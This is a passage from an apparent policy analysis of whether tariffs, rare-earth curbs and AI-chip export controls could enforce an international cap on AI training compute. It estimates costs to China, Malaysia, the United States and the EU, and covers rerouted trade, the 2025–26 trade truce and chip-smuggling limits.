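Unlike Washington, Europe tends to follow its own procedures for lifting a penalty, as it did with its fishing cards, but it hesitates to impose one on a strong country. In July 2025 it approved retaliatory tariffs on about €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them before they began. It did not use the Anti-Coercion Instrument over Greenland either. It would also have more trouble with trade law than the United States, because the EU and China both belong to a substitute appeal system at the WTO, where China could take a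 complaint about a European surcharge to a binding decision.

A larger group of countries might be bolder. Weisel reports that the EU and the members of a Pacific trade agreement, nearly forty countries, are considering common trade rules and could extend them to AI, though she thinks the US government may try to block any rules it dislikes. So far the talks have been about standards and cooperation, and nobody has proposed a joint tariff.

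For the accord to bind the United States, China must also be able to threaten and impose tariffs. It can do so quickly. In April 2025 its government answered three American tariff increases within days, without waiting for a legislative vote or a court ruling. But no independent Chinese judge would examine the evidence against an American company accused of secret training, so the United States would be unlikely to accept China's finding.

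## What a tariff costs each side and how it is avoided

A sender can impose a surcharge promptly, lift it as promised and still fail if the target loses little from it. China is the hardest case, because it can train frontier models and depends much less on American customers than it did in 2018.

The United States imported about $539 billion of Chinese goods that year. In the year to June 2026 it imported about $269 billion, according to BEA (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Most of the fall is recent. Lazzaro (2026) reports that imports dropped by nearly 30% in 2025, to $308 billion, after falling by only 9% between 2015 and 2024. Monthly imports rose from $19.8 billion in April 2026 to $27.1 billion in August, according to the St. Louis Fed's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from China (IMPCH)* (2026), though they often rise over the summer as shops stock up for Christmas.

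China's sales to the United States equal about 1.3% of its roughly $20 trillion annual output, and some of that money pays for imported parts. An estimate in China-US Focus assumes that 71 cents of each dollar stays in China, and puts the cost of ending all trade with the United States at about 1.2% of GDP. Because the estimate starts from China's trade surplus, it implicitly assumes that Chinese producers could replace American goods at no cost. It also uses figures from when the two countries traded more.

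If all $269 billion of sales disappeared and the workers and factories behind them stood idle, China would lose about $190 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP. No American tariff could directly cost China much more than that, although mass layoffs could do further damage.

### Who has paid since 2018

American importers have paid most of the cost of US tariffs, but economists disagree about how much. Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman estimate that importers bore 80% of the cost of the 2018–19 tariffs and 94% for the 2025 tariffs, according to NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026). *America's own goal*, by Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues, puts the American share for 2025 at 96%, based on records of more than 25 million shipments.

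Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, found that nearly 90% of the burden fell on American companies and consumers. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that their estimate fell from 94% for the first eight months of the year to 86% by November, so exporters may have absorbed a larger share as the year went on.

The economist Caroline Freund gets a very different result, with foreigners absorbing 47% of the tariff burden, according to Durante and York's *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*. She gives more weight to goods the United States bought in large quantities before the trade war, whereas an unweighted average can treat a product with $100 of imports as equal to one with $100 billion. But part of the apparent price cut by exporters may come from American buyers switching to cheaper, lower-quality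 versions of the same product, which Freund's method does not completely rule out.

Hinz and colleagues found that exporters kept their prices but sold less, so the tariffs hurt exporters even under the 96% estimate.

In China, that loss fell heavily on a few places. *Illuminating the Effects of the US-China Tariff War on China's Economy* (Chor and Li, 2021) uses satellite measurements of night-time light to estimate local incomes after the 2018–19 tariffs. About 70% of the population lived in areas with almost no direct exposure. In the areas hit hardest, home to some 35 million people, or 2.5% of the population, income per person fell by about 2.5% relative to unaffected areas. That is enough for provincial officials to complain about, but Beijing could afford to compensate the people affected.

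A US tariff costs American buyers much more than it costs the economy as a whole, because the Treasury keeps the duty and protected producers gain. Pablo Fajgelbaum and co-authors estimated that the 2018 trade war cost American buyers of imports $51 billion, but the country as a whole only about $7 billion after counting those gains. Voters notice the cost to buyers more easily than the net loss.

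### A 25-point surcharge on Chinese goods

Suppose the United States added 25 percentage points to its existing tariffs on the $269 billion of goods it buys from China. The events of 2025 give a rough idea of how far those imports would fall. By Chad Bown's count, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 21% in January to about 47% in November, after a brief peak above 100%. Imports fell by 30% that year. The peak and the rush to buy before it distorted that figure, so a fall of 20% to 40% seems a reasonable estimate.

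China loses income when its companies sell less in the United States, and it may lose more if they cut prices on the goods they still sell there. The calculation counts 71 cents of each dollar of lost sales as lost Chinese income. Companies replace some of those sales elsewhere, but the share used is a guess. For price cuts, the calculation uses a range from 4% of the tariff (Hinz and colleagues) to 47% (Freund), or discounts of about 1% to 12% under a 25-point surcharge.

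| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in US imports from China | 20% ($54 billion) | 30% ($81 billion) | 40% ($108 billion) |
| Lost sales replaced elsewhere | 75% | 50% | None |
| Income lost on those sales | $10 billion | $29 billion | $76 billion |
| Income lost to discounts | $2 billion | $11 billion | $19 billion |
| Total loss per year | $12 billion | $40 billion | $95 billion |
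| Share of China's GDP | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The high estimate is unlikely, because exporters who cut prices by 12% should lose fewer orders, and most companies that lose American customers will look for others. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income, about 16 times the middle estimate here.

In the middle case, the cost to Americans looks manageable. Buyers would still import $188 billion from China and owe $47 billion in extra duty, of which Chinese discounts would cover $11 billion. Americans would pay the other $36 billion, mostly to their own government. If buyers who switched to other suppliers paid 10% more on average, they would spend another $8 billion, none of which would be government revenue.

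A 25-point surcharge on Chinese goods would slightly raise the prices American shoppers pay. Liberty Street Economics' *How Fast Do Tariffs Pass Through into Consumer Prices?* (2026) estimates that each percentage point added to the average American tariff raises the price of consumer goods by about a quarter of a percent after a year. China supplies about 8% of American imports, so the surcharge would add about two points to the average tariff and raise those prices by about 0.5%. Because the two countries trade less than they did, the surcharge would cost the United States fairly little before retaliation, but it would also put little pressure on China.

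### Smaller states that host data centres

Malaysia, which has become one of Asia's main sites for new data centres, has far more to lose. According to the BEA, it sold about $70 billion of goods to the United States in the year to June 2026. That is around 15% of its GDP. If only half of each export dollar stays in the country and the middle case's other assumptions hold, a 25-point surcharge would cost Malaysia about $8 billion a year, or nearly 2% of GDP.

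Complying would also be easier for Malaysia than for China. Malaysia would lose some investment and electricity sales by refusing to permit a foreign company's training run, whereas China would have to give up a national programme. The weak point is that American companies would quickly ask for exemptions, because about two-thirds of US imports from Malaysia are advanced technology products, including chips that those companies send there for packaging.

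The tariff would barely hurt other states that host a great deal of computing power, because they export little that it would affect. Saudi Arabia, which is also building large AI data centres, sold the United States about $11 billion worth of goods over the same year, roughly 1% of its GDP. Around 70% of its sales to the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were crude oil, which it could sell elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates is in a similar position, having sold the United States about $7.5 billion worth of goods in 2024.

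### Why spending does not show what cheating is worth

In mid-2025, Bank of America estimated that China's companies and government would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI that year. A $40 billion surcharge looks substantial compared with that. A surcharge on American goods would look much smaller relative to American spending, because Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres.

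But neither figure measures what a state would gain by breaking the accord. That gain is only the extra value of what the cap forbids, which could be far less than the total investment. Most of the spending could continue under a cap, because companies need data centres to serve customers and to train smaller models.

An illegal model could be worth far more than it cost to train, so the training cost is a poor estimate of its value. Training a model up to Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days on H100s, which would cost about $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

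Governments mainly want frontier AI to give them a lead over their rivals, and the value of that lead depends on what AI can do next. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the dispute among Americans over AI systems that build their own successors. One camp, which includes Anthropic, thinks the first country to automate this fully could gain a decisive advantage. The other, which includes Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, thinks it would be another step in ordinary development. A surcharge of a few tens of billions of dollars a year might outweigh the gain if the second camp is right, but if the first is right, the gain would far exceed any surcharge on $269 billion of trade.

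The American and Chinese governments have both been willing to impose costs of billions of dollars on their own companies to improve their position in AI, which gives some indication of how much they value it. In April 2025, Washington restricted sales of an Nvidia chip to China, and Nvidia said it would lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying American chips that would have helped them, in order to build up a domestic industry. But Trump later allowed more chip sales to China, so Washington, at least, weighs its lead in AI against other interests.

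A surcharge would also have to cost China far more than cheating is worth, because China might cheat without incurring it. With the invented detection rates used earlier, avoiding secret training would reduce China's expected loss by only a tenth of the surcharge's full cost, so the $40 billion loss would deter only breaches worth less than $4 billion a year.

### How goods get round a tariff

China supplied 22% of American goods imports at the end of 2017, 12% in late 2024 and 8% by September 2025, according to Gopinath and Neiman. Much of this trade went to China's neighbours. In the first seven months of 2026, the United States imported $150 billion of goods from Vietnam, 40% more than a year earlier and almost as much as it imported from China. Imports from Mexico, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand set monthly records in July (BEA, 2026).

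How much this helps China depends on what happened in between. Take a $100 lamp that used to come from Guangdong:

- An exporter may ship the same lamp through Vietnam with false papers. China loses little apart from the middleman's fee.
- A Vietnamese factory may assemble the lamp from $60 worth of Chinese parts. China then loses $40 of the sale.
- A Vietnamese company may make the whole lamp, in which case China loses the full $100, unless a Chinese investor owns the factory and takes home the profit.

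Gopinath and Neiman leave open how much of the growth in imports comes from shifted production and how much from relabelled Chinese goods. Trade totals cannot separate the two, and some of the growth has nothing to do with China. Imports from Taiwan rose by $63 billion in the first seven months of 2026, almost all of it in advanced technology products. American companies were probably buying Taiwanese servers and chips for AI data centres, which they would have wanted even without a tariff on China.

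Companies that expand elsewhere do not necessarily leave China. China Focus cites a study of Japanese multinationals in China between 2012 and 2022, in which 81% took some step to reduce their exposure to the country. Only about a fifth cut back their ties, while 43% expanded in other countries and kept their Chinese operations as they were.

Chinese exporters also found other customers. According to Chinese figures, exports to the United States fell by about 20% in 2025, but total exports rose by more than 5% and the trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion. Some of the sales to other countries would have happened without the tariffs, but the growth in total exports despite the steep fall in American orders still fits the low or middle case above much better than the high one.

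Importers can also pay less than the announced tariff without rerouting goods. In September 2025 the average announced American tariff was 27.4%, but importers paid 14.1%. Gopinath and Neiman attribute the gap to delays for goods already at sea, exemptions, greater use of the North American trade agreement, and evasion or uneven enforcement. A surcharge with a published starting date would also encourage importers to stockpile before it took effect. American imports from Ireland fell from $95 billion in the first seven months of 2025, when drug companies were rushing to beat an expected tariff on medicines, to $35 billion in the same months of 2026.

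A tariff imposed by a coalition would be harder to avoid than one imposed by a single country. The United States takes about 7% of China's exports. If the European Union imposed the surcharge too, it would cover more than a fifth of those exports, and Chinese companies could no longer make up for lost American sales by selling more in Europe. But American buyers who switched suppliers would be bidding against Europeans for the same Vietnamese goods, so the surcharge would also cost the United States more.

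The coalition would also need help from the countries through which goods could be rerouted. Vietnam profits when a tariff falls on China, so it has little reason to join in or to examine certificates of origin closely. Coalition members could tax goods by the origin of their parts, but customs officers would then have to trace the parts in each product. Members could instead apply the surcharge to every non-member, as in Nordhaus's climate club, but more countries would then be ready to retaliate.

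### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's most effective retaliation in 2025 was restricting rare-earth exports rather than imposing tariffs. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers use these magnets in motors, and arms manufacturers use them in missiles and aircraft. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus, and an even larger share of refining.

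Chinese officials issued export licences slowly. By May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had stopped making one of its models in Chicago for a week. A tax on the rare-earth trade would raise almost nothing, because the United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, but carmakers cannot finish their cars without the magnets.

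The two governments cut their tariffs in May and then argued over whether China was issuing licences as it had promised. They settled that dispute in London in June. In late September, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China answered on 9 October with controls on five more metals and on some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened the extra 100% tariff the next day.

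At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licensing system. The United States dropped its threat of a 100% tariff, halved the fentanyl surcharge and suspended its new rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries.

The Americans backed down that spring partly because of rare earths, but investors had also been selling US government bonds and retailers were warning of empty shelves. The October episode is better evidence of China's leverage. China used its controls to win the suspension of an American security rule as well as relief from a tariff. If Washington announced a surcharge over a secret training run, Beijing could reply with the same controls, and American officials would know that when deciding whether to act.

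The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm goods. The United States extended the deal despite the shortfall, much as it had earlier left the Phase One targets unenforced.

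China completed its side of the truce extension on 9 November, a day before the deadline (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). It will hold off an additional 24% tariff on American goods until 10 January 2027 but keep a 10% tariff in place, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months*. It also extended the pause on its rare-earth curbs (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). The Shenzhen summit ten days later brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

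A surcharge imposed during the truce would probably end it. That would bring back the suspended tariffs and end the rare-earth licences and whatever else the two governments were negotiating. But China weakens its threat to withhold rare earths each time it carries it out. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries take years to build, but once they are running, Beijing will not be able to stop an American car factory so easily.

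### If the United States broke the accord

China could not do much with tariffs alone. It bought about $106 billion of American goods in the year to June 2026. If a 25-point surcharge cost American exporters about 15% of those sales, the same share as in the middle case for China, they would lose $16 billion a year, or about 0.05% of American GDP. The United States could also compensate those affected. When China stopped buying American soybeans for several months in 2025, the Trump administration announced $12 billion in aid for farmers.

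Restricting rare earth exports would give Beijing much more leverage than a tariff on soybeans. Beijing could also refuse export licences for sales to particular companies, such as suppliers of data-centre equipment, so that the pressure fell on businesses more closely involved in the breach. But it could not block sales by the leading American AI developers, because they do not offer their models in China.

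The European Union bought roughly $441 billion in goods from the United States over the same year, about four times as much as China did. By the same arithmetic, the American loss would be $66 billion. Together, China and the EU could inflict a loss of about 0.3% of American GDP, slightly more than the United States could impose on China by itself. That is still much less than four American companies spend on data centres.

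Europe could instead pass a law banning from its market any AI model whose developer had broken the cap. American companies sell Europe hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of services a year, and the ban would penalise the company that did the training rather than soybean farmers. The Netherlands could also refuse export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines. However, most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a ban on selling the machines to the United States would take a long time to have much effect, and ASML relies on parts from California.

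Europe's dependence on American weapons, gas and cloud computing is the larger obstacle. China has retaliated against the United States, while the EU approved countermeasures in 2025 and then suspended them. An agreement that relied on European tariffs to restrain the United States would need governments willing to risk a much wider dispute.

### Withholding chips instead

Export controls on AI chips can make a breach harder to commit as well as more expensive. They also affect AI companies directly, so they don't depend on exporters in other industries, such as toymakers, lobbying their government to comply.

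As of early December 2026, Washington was tightening these controls but had not settled its policy. China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. According to Rhodium Group, a rule the Commerce Department issued in November stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. It also requires licences for chip sales to five countries where the risk of smuggling is high, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Later that month the department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in the region. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the truce.

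Rhodium Group compares selling China supervised access to American computing power with enforcing strict controls and withdrawing the H200 licences. For each policy, it estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030. The estimates depend heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production.

| American policy | Slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | Fast growth in Chinese chipmaking |
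|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls produce the larger American lead in both columns. But critics argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to supply itself. If supervised access led to slow growth and strict controls to fast growth, the American lead would be about fivefold under both policies, and the United States would have given up the sales without gaining a larger lead. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

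Strict controls do more in the short run. Rhodium Group estimates that they would double the American lead in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. That could matter a great deal for an accord meant to last two or three years, but less for one meant to last decades.

Even then, a shortage of chips would not enforce a low cap. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. A thousand of them, or 0.05%, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Cutting off new supplies would not affect chips already in Chinese data centres, which can run for years. Reaching a cap of 10^27 FLOP would take a million H100s about a month, so a shortage would make that harder.

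Chip sales are also an awkward reward. Offering Beijing more H200s for obeying a cap would give China the means to break it later, whereas a tariff cut on toys would not. The United States also has less left to withhold as a threat, because it already keeps its best chips from China. To regain that threat, it would first have to relax the controls and make continued sales depend on compliance.

This problem is smaller for states that host data centres but make no advanced chips. The United States could require quarterly compute reports as a licence condition for chips going to Malaysia or the Gulf, and stop further shipments if a report did not arrive. Saudi Arabia could find another buyer for its oil within weeks, but it would struggle to replace a cancelled order of Nvidia chips.
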